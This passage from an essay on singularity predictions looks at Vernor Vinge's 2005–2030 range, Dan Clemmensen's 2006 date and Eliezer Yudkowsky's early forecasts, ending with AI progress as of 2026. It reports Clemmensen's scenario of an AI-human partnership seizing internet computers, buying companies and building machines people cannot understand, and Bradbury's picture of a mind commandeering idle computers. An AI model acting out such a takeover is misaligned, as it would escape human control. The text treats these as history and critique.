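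Vinge's argument supports 2005 as the earliest date better than it supports 2030 as the latest. He expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, and concluded that self-aware machines would probably not arrive until hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. If hardware might not match the brain until 2032, and the software would take longer, an arrival after 2030 should not have surprised him.

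Vinge also described what people would see if the singularity was not coming. Hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. The world would have some very powerful computers, but none would ever "wake up". It would probably look like a golden age, and also like the end of progress. Few of the forecasters and prophets described so far told their audience in advance what would show that their predictions were wrong.

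### Restatements from 1997 to 2007

In a 1997 interview with Natasha Vita-More, Vinge said his estimates had not changed, though he gave the early limit as 2004 rather than 2005. He called the singularity "simply one of the more plausible scenarios". Max More, the co-founder of *Extropy*, quoted the interview in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024).

In 2003 Vinge annotated his 1993 paper for republication. He wrote that the range of years was still "reasonable", but that he had missed what he now considered the strongest argument against the singularity, which was that computers might become powerful enough without anyone learning to organise their parts into a superhuman mind. He put this as a half-joking law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which says that the maximum possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If hardware went from a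 thousand units of power to a million, the best software would become only twice as effective, because the logarithm rises from 3 to 6. Doubling it again would take a trillion units. Exponential progress in hardware would therefore produce only slow, steady progress in what computers can do.

Vinge therefore told readers to watch whether programmers could manage large software projects and whether they could apply ideas from biology to huge networks of processors. In an interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke the same year, he said of the singularity, "It may not happen at all."

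No superhuman intelligence had arrived by the time Vinge's range opened in 2005. That April he spoke to USENIX, an association of computing professionals. His notes, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, begin with advice on avoiding foolish futurology. He told the audience not to trust the extrapolation of a trend or "a single grand projection", but to prepare several scenarios and look out for symptoms of each. His own dates, however, came largely from extending a trend. He presented the singularity as one of four scenarios and called it "the most likely of the non-disasters".

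In another talk, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he said the singularity was "not at all a sure thing" but the most likely non-catastrophic scenario. He also listed more symptoms of failure, including the failure of large software projects and demand for hardware falling behind Moore's law.

In February 2007, Vinge devoted a lecture to the possibility that he was wrong. He was speaking to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, and his notes, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), describe an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which nobody works out how to write the software for a mind. Ambitious projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. For example, a bug in an automatic air traffic system might send a dozen aircraft to the same point. Customers see no reason to buy faster computers that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers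 improve them more slowly. Materials research then stagnates too, partly because it depends on better computers. In 2040, ten years after Vinge's deadline, elderly nerds in retirement homes are still asking where the singularity is.

Three futures could follow. In one, countries return to nuclear confrontation and destroy civilisation. In another, a smaller population lives in lasting peace and comfort. In the third, which Vinge thought more plausible than the peaceful one, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He wanted people to settle permanently beyond Earth so that one disaster could not kill everyone.

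According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of Vinge's 2007 lecture, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he began by saying that a singularity within the next few decades was still the most likely outcome. But he also described in detail how his prediction could fail, more than twenty years before its 2030 deadline.

Other people were less careful with his words. In Zorpette and Horgan's *The Singularity* (2008), a special report for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, the science journalist John Horgan wrote that according to Vinge the merger of people and machines would happen "no later than 2030". Vinge had said only that he would be surprised if it took longer. Horgan also called the singularity "the rapture for nerds", comparing it to the Christian belief that God will suddenly take the faithful to heaven, and a firm deadline makes that comparison easier.

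### "On track", from 2009 to 2011

Raymond McCauley, interviewing Vinge in October 2009 for a science-fiction convention's newsletter, asked what he called the obligatory "are we there yet?" question. In *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* (2009), Vinge repeated his range and said, "I think we're 'on track'." He thought there were four or five paths to the singularity, and that the leading one seemed to change from year to year. He said small networked computers were doing very well at the time, while "pure AI" had been "in eclipse", though he expected the supercomputers of the 2010s to produce some interesting surprises.

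He then amended his forecast to exclude catastrophes such as nuclear war.

Nine months later he told an AI conference that friends kept asking whether the singularity was on schedule. His notes, *The Technological Singularity* (2010), give the same range and the same exclusion. He counted the variety of possible paths among the strongest arguments for his view. That variety also let him keep his dates in 2009, when AI, the path most people associate with the singularity, was doing badly but another path was doing well. Someone who expected the singularity to come from AI alone would have had more reason to move the date.

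Vinge also responded to the comparison with religious apocalypse, which he said journalists and friends often made. He answered that a world full of tiny networked computers, one of his paths to the singularity, resembled animism more closely, and that religious analogies ran "in all directions" because technology now touched on the deepest questions about the mind. This is a reasonable point about the content of his ideas, but it does not address the date, which his critics found the most religious feature.

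In *A Chat with Vernor Vinge* (Ottinger, 2011), Vinge said that, barring catastrophes such as world nuclear war, he would be surprised if the singularity had not happened by 2030. In August 2011, a commenter called Scotoma, who had considered the idea an interesting thought experiment, was taken aback that Vinge was serious about it and was reminded of people who expect the rapture within a few years. "I never realized he really believed it," Scotoma wrote later in the discussion. Another reader, Petar Belic, called the rapture comparison lazy because Vinge kept imagining futures in which the singularity never happened.

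From 1993 to 2011, then, Vinge left the end of his range alone.

### Was the exclusion an escape clause?

The 1993 paper supports the suspicion that Vinge had given himself a way out. It lists several reasons why the singularity might never happen, but they all concern whether machines can think and how much computing a brain does, not war. Vinge also wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". A nuclear war that wrecked civilisation in 2015 would have made his original forecast false but left the amended one untested.

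The amended forecast is also easier to get right. Suppose Vinge saw a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would prevent the singularity, and a 90% chance of the singularity arriving by 2030 if no such catastrophe occurred. Without the exclusion, his forecast would then have had an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of coming true.

But the exception Vinge attached to his dates in 2009 was older than the forecast itself. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes an article he published in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, ten years before the NASA paper. In it, he wrote that an author who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead needed "a nuclear war in between" to hold progress back. He had also been calling the singularity the most likely *non-catastrophic* outcome since at least 2005.

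The timing of Vinge's condition also counts in his favour, because he stated it 21 years before his deadline. Anyone can see whether a world nuclear war has happened, and none has, so he cannot yet use the condition as an excuse. John Wroe, by contrast, introduced his period of testing only after the dates for Joanna Southcott's child had failed, and nobody could check whether it was over.

The clarification was fair, but "catastrophes such as nuclear war" has no clear limit, and in 2031 a determined defender might try to include a pandemic or a financial crisis. The examples suggest that Vinge meant something that would set civilisation back, which neither the Covid-19 pandemic nor the wars since 2009 have done. He also made no exception for a political decision to stop. If governments banned advanced AI and the ban held until 2031, Vinge would have been wrong, because he had said that such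 laws would only ensure that someone else developed it first.

### The thirty-year mark and Vinge's death

Vinge's thirty years ran out in 2023, and people drew opposite conclusions from his paper. Boys Who Cried AI marks the forecast as closed and incorrect, and quotes only the sentences about thirty years and the end of the human era. A LessWrong essay, *Deep Dive* (2023), also read Vinge as predicting the event for around 2023. But ChatGPT and its successors had made superhuman AI a subject of everyday argument, and the essay called his range of 2005 to 2030 "scarily prescient" for a forecast made in the early 1990s.

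A commenter corrected the essay, noting that Vinge had written "during the next 30 years", not "in about 30 years". The commenter guessed that Vinge would have given AGI about a 75% chance by 2023 and about 8% for the following decade, and still called the prediction impressive. On those figures, however, reaching the end of 2023 without AGI was a serious setback. Only 8 of the remaining 25 percentage points were for the next ten years, so the chance of AGI by 2033 would have dropped from 83% to 32% unless other news had raised it.

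Vinge wrote that he believed the event would occur within thirty years, and it did not, though there was a great deal of other news in that time. The enthusiastic essay leaves out the failed prediction, and the website's verdict leaves out the other news.

Vinge died of Parkinson's disease on 20 March 2024, aged 79, as Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024) reported. His friend More regretted not having pressed him to have his body frozen for possible revival, because he now had no chance of seeing the future he had imagined. Another friend, Brad Templeton, who had taught at Singularity University, wrote in *Vernor Vinge, the greatest SF writer, 1944-2024* (2024) that Vinge had been born "late enough to predict it but too soon to reach it". Both men wrote as if a singularity could still come, and neither mentioned that thirty years had passed. Popular Science, writing for a wider public,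 put his warning in the title of its obituary, *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died*.

Nobody had organised their life around March 2023, so it is unsurprising that no crisis followed. The reaction was more like cases where a prophecy passes almost unnoticed than like the Great Disappointment.

### The range in December 2026

Four years remain, and most of Vinge's signs of failure have not appeared. Demand for hardware has not dried up. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That figure depends on both the number of chips sold and the power of each chip, so it doesn't prove that Moore's law has held.

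Large software projects have become easier. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how one engineer, supervising Anthropic's AI model Claude, moved about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days. The other trend Vinge said to watch, the use of ideas from biology, has been even more successful. The leading AI models are now large neural networks, whose design was loosely inspired by the brain.

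It is harder to tell whether one of his signs of an approaching singularity has appeared. He expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs until technological unemployment finally became real. Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The researchers behind the figure name AI only as a possible cause.

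Whether the event has happened depends on what "greater than human intelligence" means. If it means doing some very difficult intellectual work better than any person has, AI has reached it. In October 2026, systems at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science about how long a standard logic problem takes to solve. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that its model had found the core algorithm with no human input. In November, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

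Vinge usually set a higher standard. In 2003 he told Blaschke that he meant beings smarter than humans "in every way we think of humans being smart and creative", and in notes from 2007 and 2010 he wrote of "every intellectual and creative dimension". By this standard, the event has not happened if AI has even one lasting weakness, and current models have several.

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. It found that none of them met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. The models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. Vinge's definition compares the machine with the best people in each field, and these models fall short of that standard. The result doesn't put AI below the average person,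 because most people could not do these jobs either.

Some of the weaknesses are more basic. Google researchers built *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026) from 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models each answered at least 96% of them correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions. Almost three quarters of the wrong answers came from problems with seeing. The exam shows that models still make such mistakes, but it exaggerates how often they occur in ordinary use, because the researchers started from questions that some model had already got wrong.

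A more generous reading relies on the paths that combine people and machines. Vinge wrote that the links between them might become so close that "users may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent". A mathematician working with a 2026 model can do things that no mathematician could do alone. But Vinge thought in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test, and he did not conclude that the singularity had arrived. He must have meant something more than a person getting better results with a tool.

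Vinge described the essence of the Singularity as an "intellectual runaway", much like Good's intelligence explosion. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so part of this process has begun. But people still choose the goals and run the companies, and the human era has not ended. The headline of a Gizmodo interview from about 2011, *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, quotes him as saying that it will be "very obvious". That fits a hard takeoff better than a soft one. Nobody can know yet whether the current transition will be soft, but if it is, historians may date its start to these years.

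By Vinge's usual definition, the event had not happened by December 2026, and his forecast could still come true. His 2030 deadline falls a year after Kurzweil's date for human-level AI and fifteen years before Kurzweil's date for the singularity. Many specialists expect a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is less than Vinge required. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert answered 2050, assuming that it happens this century. The panel answered in April and May, before AI solved some of the best-known problems in mathematics and computer science that summer and autumn.

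## The Extropian list and Dan Clemmensen's singularity by 2006

Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who worked on data-communications equipment, allowed much less time for the singularity than Vinge did. In May 1996 he predicted that it would happen within ten years. He was still defending that date on the Extropians list in January 2002, and the ten years ended in May 2006.

### Clemmensen's route to the singularity

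Clemmensen (1996) set out his reasoning in a short paper, *Paths to the Singularity*, which he last revised in April 1996. He later thought he had lost it, but the Australian writer Damien Broderick had kept a copy and posted it in 2002 to SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky had founded. Clemmensen argued that technical progress feeds on itself because people use each new tool to make the next one, and that a few inventions, such as printing and the computer, had also raised the rate of growth. He expected another such invention to set off many more in very rapid succession, until "everything that can be known, will be known".

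Clemmensen considered several routes, including molecular machines that could build copies of themselves, genetic engineering, brain implants and AI. He found AI research disappointing and thought it had major gaps to fill before a computer could be intelligent by itself. His favoured route got around those gaps by having a person set goals, recognise patterns and make decisions, while a computer stored information, did the calculations and displayed the results. The display would be a moving picture, like a flight simulator or the video game *Doom*, and the person would respond with a joystick and a microphone. He thought the hardware of 1996 was probably good enough, but wrote that "the software is the hard part."

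The singularity would start when such a partnership became slightly better at technical invention than the cleverest human. Clemmensen called the partnership the ">Web" and expected it to grow in three phases:

1. It rewrites its own software until it is making the best possible use of every computer on the internet. This takes a few hours at most.
2. It buys control of suitable companies, orders new automated machine tools and uses them to build more. An entity of human-level intelligence would need between a few days and three weeks, and a cleverer one might need only hours.
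3. It builds whatever it wants, perhaps including molecular machines, and people can no longer understand what it is doing.

Clemmensen accepted that the result might end all human life, but he thought that nobody could prevent it or make it benevolent by design. He argued that delay would probably achieve nothing if the final entity was going to be bad, and that if it was going to be good, everyone who died during the delay would miss the benefits, so people should build it as soon as they could. He also worried that employees would stop turning up once they realised their jobs no longer mattered, even though somebody would still have to run the power stations and deliver food for a few more weeks.

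He also estimated that the >Web could discover in an hour what humanity would discover in the next five years, about 44,000 times as fast. He argued that if anyone could build it soon, research in any other field was a waste of resources. He concluded that most human activity, apart from maintaining civilisation and working on the >Web, was "simply make-work".

The person with the joystick is the weak point of this argument. If the software needs someone to make its decisions, it can improve itself only as fast as that person can decide. If it doesn't need the person, somebody has already filled the gaps in AI that Clemmensen was trying to get around. A few human decisions might conceivably direct an enormous amount of rewriting, but he gave no reason to expect that.

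The paper doesn't mention 2006 either. It puts the singularity in "the near future" and suggests that someone estimate how long each approach would take. The date comes from Clemmensen's later messages. In *The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, Clemmensen (1997) said he had predicted in May 1996 that the singularity would occur "within a decade", and in 2001 he gave the deadline as "no later than 2006". The forecast expired in May 2006 under the first wording and in December 2006 under the second.

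### Finney and the twenty-year horizon

The 1997 thread took its name from *The Spike*, Broderick's book about the singularity. In the thread, Clemmensen described himself as the most radical "singularitan" in the book. Yudkowsky, who considered 2008 the most probable year for the singularity, disputed this. Clemmensen replied that he had been very reassured to find Yudkowsky's work, because it made him feel less like a religious crank. Yudkowsky joked that Vinge could now call himself moderate compared with the two of them.

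Hal Finney, a programmer later known for his part in the early days of Bitcoin, was not persuaded. He wrote in the same thread that the singularity "stays about 20-30 years in the future", as AI had since the 1950s (Finney 1997). He thought people could guess what technology would do over the next ten years but had no real idea beyond twenty, so they tended to predict wonders twenty or thirty years away, by which time a great deal could plausibly have changed.

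When Yudkowsky asked how safe a date like 2008 was by that standard, Finney conceded that it was too close to fit the pattern, but added that few people would find it reasonable. The same applies to Clemmensen's 2006. A forecaster who names a year within the next ten lacks the protection of a distant date, because he can expect to be around when the year arrives.

Finney also distrusted the exponential curves behind these forecasts. Growth in a technology often follows an S-shape, which looks exponential at first and then levels off, as the speed of sewing machines had. He recalled that in 1961 the writer G. Harry Stine had extrapolated the trend in how fast people could travel and found that human speed would become infinite in 1982. Finney expected computing to reach a limit within ten years, because chipmakers could not keep shrinking silicon parts and lowering their voltage.

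He was mostly wrong about that. Chipmakers were still shrinking silicon parts in 2007, although processor clock speeds had stalled by then, partly because of the voltage problem he described. Brian Atkins (1997), who co-founded the Singularity Institute three years later, was more accurate. He expected hardware to keep improving for at least twenty years but agreed with Finney that software would be slow, and asked whether "super-hardware without AI software" would cause a singularity at all. Computers improved greatly between 1997 and 2006, but no singularity followed.

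Clemmensen put more trust in hardware. In *The Singularity* (1998), he wrote that twenty more years of Moore's law would multiply several measures of computing capability by a million. That requires a doubling every year, and at one doubling every eighteen months the gain is about ten thousand. In the same message he called the productivity of software development "horrible". This was an awkward admission eight years before his deadline, because his 1996 paper had made better programming tools a major factor in how soon the singularity would come.

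### Hanson asks for a timing argument

Robin Hanson wanted the list to examine such claims properly. He said he had organised the 1998 discussion of Vinge's concept because conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to test any one idea. On 7 September, the second day of open debate, he posted a message titled *Clarifying Timing Claims*.

Hanson argued that most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman AI might appear sometime in the next billion years and create a world that is hard to imagine now. He considered Vinge's claim radical because Vinge expected this within a few decades, with the transformation itself taking only a few more years. Hanson thought it reasonable of Vinge to allow for a slower transition, but believed Vinge still needed an argument that a fast one was likely.

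Hanson then tried to work out Vinge's argument, which he took to be that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking speed up. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and that economic growth had barely changed during the twentieth century even as computers became far faster. Even if faster processors did speed up progress, he argued, Vinge still had to say by how much.

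Finney doubted the dates but defended the mechanism. He argued that computers might have had little effect so far because they still did only a small share of the world's thinking, and that this share was growing quickly. Hanson answered that if computing power kept growing at its usual rate even after it dominated the economy, the economy might double every two years or so. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but perhaps still too slow for Vinge's scenario. The argument gave even less support to Clemmensen's three weeks.

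Hanson had asked for a case for the dates, but nobody in the discussion made one. Vinge restated his position, saying that a few more years of progress could plausibly lead to superhuman intelligence and that what followed would be harder to understand than past advances. Hanson concluded that Vinge held strong opinions about timing but was unwilling to defend them, and he gave up trying to focus the debate. Vinge did rank the possible outcomes by likelihood, and the second on his list was that there would be no singularity because people never learned to manage complicated software.

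Hanson kept asking how people arrived at their dates. In May 2000 a list member reported, with some surprise, that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky now expected real AI in about 2073. Hanson (2000), in *Confronting The Singularity Conference*, called this "a pretty specific date" and asked how Minsky had calculated it.

### Saving for college in 2008

Clemmensen rejoined the list in July 2001 after a few years away. In *Re-introducing Dan Clemmensen* (Clemmensen, 2001), he said he still expected the singularity no later than 2006. He also said he had told Broderick that people should disregard any prediction made more than a year in advance, which would include his own.

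That October another member asked whether there was a term for people who made no plans more than eight or ten years ahead. In *Posthuman Politics*, Clemmensen (2001) replied that he was "still on track for 2006", but that he and his wife were saving for retirement in about 2015 and for their youngest daughter's college, which she would start in 2008. He explained that his projection might be wrong, and that if it was right, money would mean nothing anyway.

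This is good reasoning, because the savings would be useful only if the singularity didn't happen. But in 1996 he had argued that a purely rational society would divert all its useful resources to the >Web, and he plainly didn't run his household that way. Unlike the most committed of Dorothy Martin's followers, he had given up nothing for his date, so he lacked the commitment that Festinger thought a believer needed to keep believing after a prediction failed.

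Few others shared Clemmensen's view. In 1998 he had joked that the "radical singulatarian community" consisted of himself and perhaps one other member, Eugene Leitl. When he gave his date in 2001, Steve Nichols compared the debate to the Y2K scare and to people who expected the world to end at the millennium, except that the singularity was a "moveable feast", so believers could more easily explain away its failure to happen. Clemmensen responded by asking Nichols for his own projection for human existence in 2020. He could have replied that his date, "no later than 2006", was about as fixed as any on the list.

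### "A guess, but it is not completely ridiculous"

By January 2002 some members had lost track of who had predicted 2006. In *When Singularity?*, Rafal Smigrodzki (2002) referred in passing to the singularity arriving "as predicted in 2006". Yudkowsky told him that he knew of only Clemmensen predicting that, and Smigrodzki admitted he had thought the prediction was Yudkowsky's.

Clemmensen (2002), in *We're stuck with each other*, then warned Smigrodzki to be "very careful with that prediction" because his date was arbitrary. He had simply said in 1996 that the singularity would happen within ten years. He still believed he was right, though, and as far as he could tell, everyone else who had changed their prediction had moved it earlier, towards his.

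That would have been weak support even if true. Members of a small list read one another's messages, so when several of them moved their dates, they may have been influenced by each other rather than by any news about machines. Clemmensen himself said in October that the newer mainstream projections were 2015 to 2020, at least nine years after his. People who moved from 2035 to 2018 would have come closer to his date but still disagreed with it.

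He then explained why nobody should expect to see the singularity coming. If exponential change was driving it, the evidence would not become obvious to most people until the singularity was nearly upon them. Or it might come as a "phase change", in which the base of computing power was already rich enough and only a single breakthrough was missing. An individual or a small group could then create a superintelligence without warning. As the base improved, the breakthrough needed would shrink. He concluded that 2006 was "a guess, but it is not completely ridiculous".

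### What could have counted against 2006

The exponential argument explains why the public might not notice, but a careful observer would still have plenty to check. If computing capability doubles every eighteen months and reaches the critical level in May 2006, it must already have reached about a seventh of that level by January 2002 and half by late 2004. This growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so anyone who knew what to measure, and how much of it a superintelligence needed, could have projected years ahead whether capability would reach the critical level on time, but Clemmensen specified neither.

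A few hours later, Robert Bradbury (2002) made much the same point in *Singularity and AIs*, after some teasing about an esteemed Extropian making an arbitrary prediction. He wrote that the curves for processor speed, data storage and bandwidth were all fairly predictable. He expected people who understood the idea of the singularity to see it coming, and thought "most people" would miss it only because they did not know which signs to look for.

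The phase-change argument is much harder to test. Suppose Clemmensen had spread his probability over the ten years in proportion to the computing power available at each moment, again assuming that computing power doubles every eighteen months. Only about an eighth of the probability would have fallen before January 2002, so nearly six years without a singularity should hardly have troubled him. But the same reasoning would have applied equally to someone who had picked 2009 or 2020, so it gave nobody a reason to believe in 2006.

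Some observations could have counted against the forecast before the deadline, such as a halt in hardware progress, as Finney expected, or proof that the necessary breakthrough was large. The best test was in Clemmensen's own paper. He had said that the tools for human-computer collaboration were immediately useful and that people could develop them step by step. If partnerships were approaching the critical level, programmers and engineers should therefore have been getting dramatically more inventive from year to year. By January 2002 he could have asked whether that was happening. He pointed instead to the growth in computing capacity, although in 1996 he had thought the existing hardware was probably sufficient.

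Bradbury also considered what would happen after a breakthrough. He expected IBM's Blue Gene supercomputer to provide roughly human-level computing power before 2006, but it would fill a room, and clever programming might make the resulting mind only ten to a hundred times better. To improve further, the mind would need new hardware, which people would have to supply unless it had machines that could build almost anything from raw matter. It could try to take over idle computers on the internet, but slow connections would limit how well the parts of the mind could work together, and people who noticed might unplug the computers. Bradbury agreed that 2006 was not ridiculous but preferred 2016, which has also passed.

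Clemmensen made these arguments more than four years before his deadline, so they were not excuses for a failure. They could have served as excuses later, whether or not he used them that way.

### Spring 2006

The date passed without a superintelligence. Blue Gene had been running since 2004, and nobody had written a mind for it.

How Clemmensen reacted when his date passed is unknown. Searches of the April and May 2006 archives of SL4 and extropy-chat, by then the Extropians' main list, found no message from him and no mention of his forecast by anyone else. The searches did not cover every message, and he may have discussed it elsewhere. He may also have changed his mind at any time after January 2002.

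Both lists did carry messages about other people's dates that spring. On 13 April, Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded the announcement of a free one-day conference in a message titled *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. The keynote speaker, Kurzweil, expected computers to pass for human in conversation by 2029. The conference took place ten years to the month after Clemmensen made his prediction.

On 3 May an SL4 member, Bob Seidensticker, asked what to do about irresponsible predictions that the public believed. Yudkowsky (2006) answered in *Anti-singularity spam* that building an AI would be easier than getting people "to stop trying to predict AI's arrival time". He was complaining about popular futurism in general and did not mention Clemmensen.

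### The surviving lists in 2025 and 2026

Twenty years later, John Clark, who had taken part in the 1998 debate, was still posting about dates to ExI Chat, the successor to extropy-chat, and to his own list, Extropolis. In *When will the singularity happen?*, Clark (2025) collected forecasts from the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed that AI would be broadly better than all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Elon Musk thought AI would be smarter than the smartest human "probably next year, within two years". Clark did not say when Musk made that prediction, so readers couldn't tell which year he meant.

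Clark had also quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that AI might already have surpassed human intelligence. Russell Standish, a programmer, replied on the Everything List, a separate discussion group that received the same message, that Altman was overstating things. Standish had been using GitHub's AI coding system, Copilot. He thought it worked at about the level of an intern, sometimes fixing a bug at the first attempt and sometimes missing the point completely. He predicted superhuman AI at the end of the decade, "maybe", and the singularity in fifteen to twenty years. The rest of the thread was mostly an argument between Clark and another member about whether an AI would mind being switched off.

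Standish's work with Copilot looks much like the collaboration Clemmensen described in 1996, in which a person chose the goals and judged the results while the computer did the rest. It arrived about two decades late and came out of the AI research he had hoped to do without.

The dates came up again in April 2026, when Clark (2026) reported in *Human extinction outlook* that the *AI 2027* group had moved its estimate later. Standish was still betting on at least another decade. He thought AGI already existed but people were confusing it with the singularity, which would require AI to improve itself and take over production, including chipmakers such as Intel and TSMC. He called doing all that in two to four years "a tall order", whereas Clemmensen had allowed three weeks for the takeover of industry.

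Clark replied that it was hard to say when AI would reach a given milestone, because self-reinforcing processes tend to grow exponentially or faster. In 2002, Clemmensen had used the same property of exponential growth to defend a particular year.

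## Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute: 2008, and 2005 to 2020

Yudkowsky was 18 in October 1997, when he told Clemmensen and Finney that the singularity would most probably come in 2008. Less than three years later he co-founded an institute to bring it about, and in 2001 the institute gave a range of 2005 to 2020. Unlike Clemmensen, who had gone on saving for retirement, Yudkowsky built his working life around his predicted dates, but he stopped believing in them before they passed.

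### The calculation of October 1997

Yudkowsky got 2008 from other people's forecasts. He wrote in his reply to Clemmensen that between 1980 and 1995 the expected date of the singularity had moved from 2035 to 2020. If the date kept moving one year earlier every year, the estimate in any year *t* would be 2035 − (*t* − 1980). The singularity would arrive when that estimate equaled the current year, which gives *t* = 2007.5, close to Yudkowsky's 2008.

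In 1995 the estimated date of the singularity was 2020, 25 years away. A year later the estimate was 2019, 23 years away. If the wait kept shrinking by two years every year, it would end twelve and a half years after 1995.

He called this "my oddest calculating method yet" and found it "strangely compelling, perhaps because it sounds so meta", so he may have been half joking. But he was still defending the 2008 date more than three years later.

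Any two forecasts lie on a straight line, so the method finds a steady trend whatever the numbers are. The answer also depends heavily on those numbers, and Yudkowsky wasn't sure of them. Later the same day he told Finney that he was going from memory because he had lent out his books. He thought the 2035 figure came from Hans Moravec, who had made the first calculation of when AI would match people, in about 1980 or possibly 1984. If it was 1984, the estimate had moved fifteen years earlier in eleven years, and the same method gives 2005. Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*, put strong AI at about 2010. If the calculation started from that forecast, the expected date would have moved ten years later in the seven years between 1988 and 1995, and at that rate the singularity would never come.

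Even a long and accurate record of forecasts would be weak evidence about the singularity itself. The average estimate can change without the singularity being any closer, because different people are forecasting, because they define the singularity differently, or because they have read one another's work. A careful forecaster also shouldn't expect their own estimate to drift in a known direction. Someone in 1995 who could see that their forecast was bound to reach 2008 should have said 2008 immediately. The trend would therefore be useful only if forecasters were reliably slow to account for evidence that the singularity was closer, and Yudkowsky would have needed far more than two forecasts to show that. Finney thought the opposite, that the date always stayed 20 or 30 years away.

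In the same message, Yudkowsky wrote that the singularity could happen any day, and that for all anyone knew at the time, it might have happened when Douglas Lenat first ran Eurisko, an early program that could discover its own rules of thumb. He put the latest date at 2025, because he expected so much to change by then that 2025 would be like the 22nd century to someone used to the pace of 1974. He also gave two-to-one odds that either the singularity or "worlddeath" would follow within two years once "Big Money" began pouring into the project. By 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars a year trying to build AGI, but neither the singularity nor "worlddeath" had happened by the end of 2025, when his latest date also passed. His odds had left a one-in-three chance that neither would happen within the two years.

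### A deadline set by nanotechnology

Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he expected molecular nanotechnology to destroy humanity first. The idea, popularised by the engineer Eric Drexler, was to use tiny machines to build almost any structure atom by atom. In an essay he last revised in about 1999, Yudkowsky said Drexler expected the technology in about 2013, and added, "My own guess would be no later than 2010." He thought it would be powerful enough to destroy the planet and that deliberate misuse was virtually certain. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, drew public attention back to the passage in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022).

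In 1999 Yudkowsky also wrote that the most realistic date for a *seed AI*, a program that improves its own code until it becomes superintelligent, was 2020, and that nanotechnological war would come before 2015. By those dates, the war would come at least five years before the AI could prevent it, so someone had to develop the AI sooner.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set out a plan to finish a seed AI by 2010, or preferably by 2005. He called the document an "interventionist timeline", meaning that it described how to change the future rather than what would probably happen. The target date was the probable deadline for getting there before more destructive technologies, and he said it was "not the most likely date". He planned to release the AI's basic design as open-source software and sell it first as a tool for finding bugs in other programs, so that a whole industry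 would help to develop it. A nonprofit "Singularity Institute" would pay for the first prototype and the final project.

Yudkowsky chose 2010 as the target because he believed nanotechnology would become deadly at about that time. That prediction was wrong, since nobody had built Drexler's machines by 2010, and 2015 passed without a war fought with them. Missing the target doesn't itself prove a belief false, because the project may only have lacked money or people.

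It is less clear how certain Yudkowsky was of extinction. Garfinkel interprets him as predicting it as the default outcome. Rob Bensinger, who works at the institute (now called MIRI), replied that "virtual certainty" might apply only to some misuse of the technology, which would not necessarily kill everyone. Bensinger accepted that Yudkowsky had been badly wrong about the timing.

### Why the date moved earlier

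In January 2001 Jim Fehlinger, a member of the Extropians list, remarked that Yudkowsky's predicted date for the singularity kept getting earlier. As Fehlinger remembered it, the date had been 2035, then 2025, and was now 2008, before he would have paid off his mortgage. Yudkowsky replied in the thread *What's in store for 2008?* that Fehlinger shouldn't count on escaping the mortgage, because the range still went up to 2020. He added that 2025 now seemed so far past the expected date that Fehlinger could rely on the singularity having happened by then.

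Yudkowsky gave four reasons for the change:

1. He had once imagined the whole human race linking its computers to build a seed AI. He now believed he had worked out how to build one himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers.
2. He had lowered his estimate of the computing power needed by a factor of between a thousand and ten thousand. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so he thought the brain used its billions of neurons mainly to make up for their slowness. A fast computer could do the same work one step after another.
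3. Nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected. To a lesser extent so had cognitive science, commercial AI and the spread of the idea of the singularity.
4. He had changed the question. He used to ask how ludicrous it was to think he would ever collect a cent of Social Security. Now he asked when he would have to do something if he wanted to do it before the singularity.

The second reason could explain the whole change. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, needing a thousand to ten thousand times less of it moves the date forward by 15 to 20 years, from 2025 to between 2005 and 2010. This works only if hardware was holding AI back. Computers became far more powerful over the following years without producing a seed AI, so something else must have been missing.

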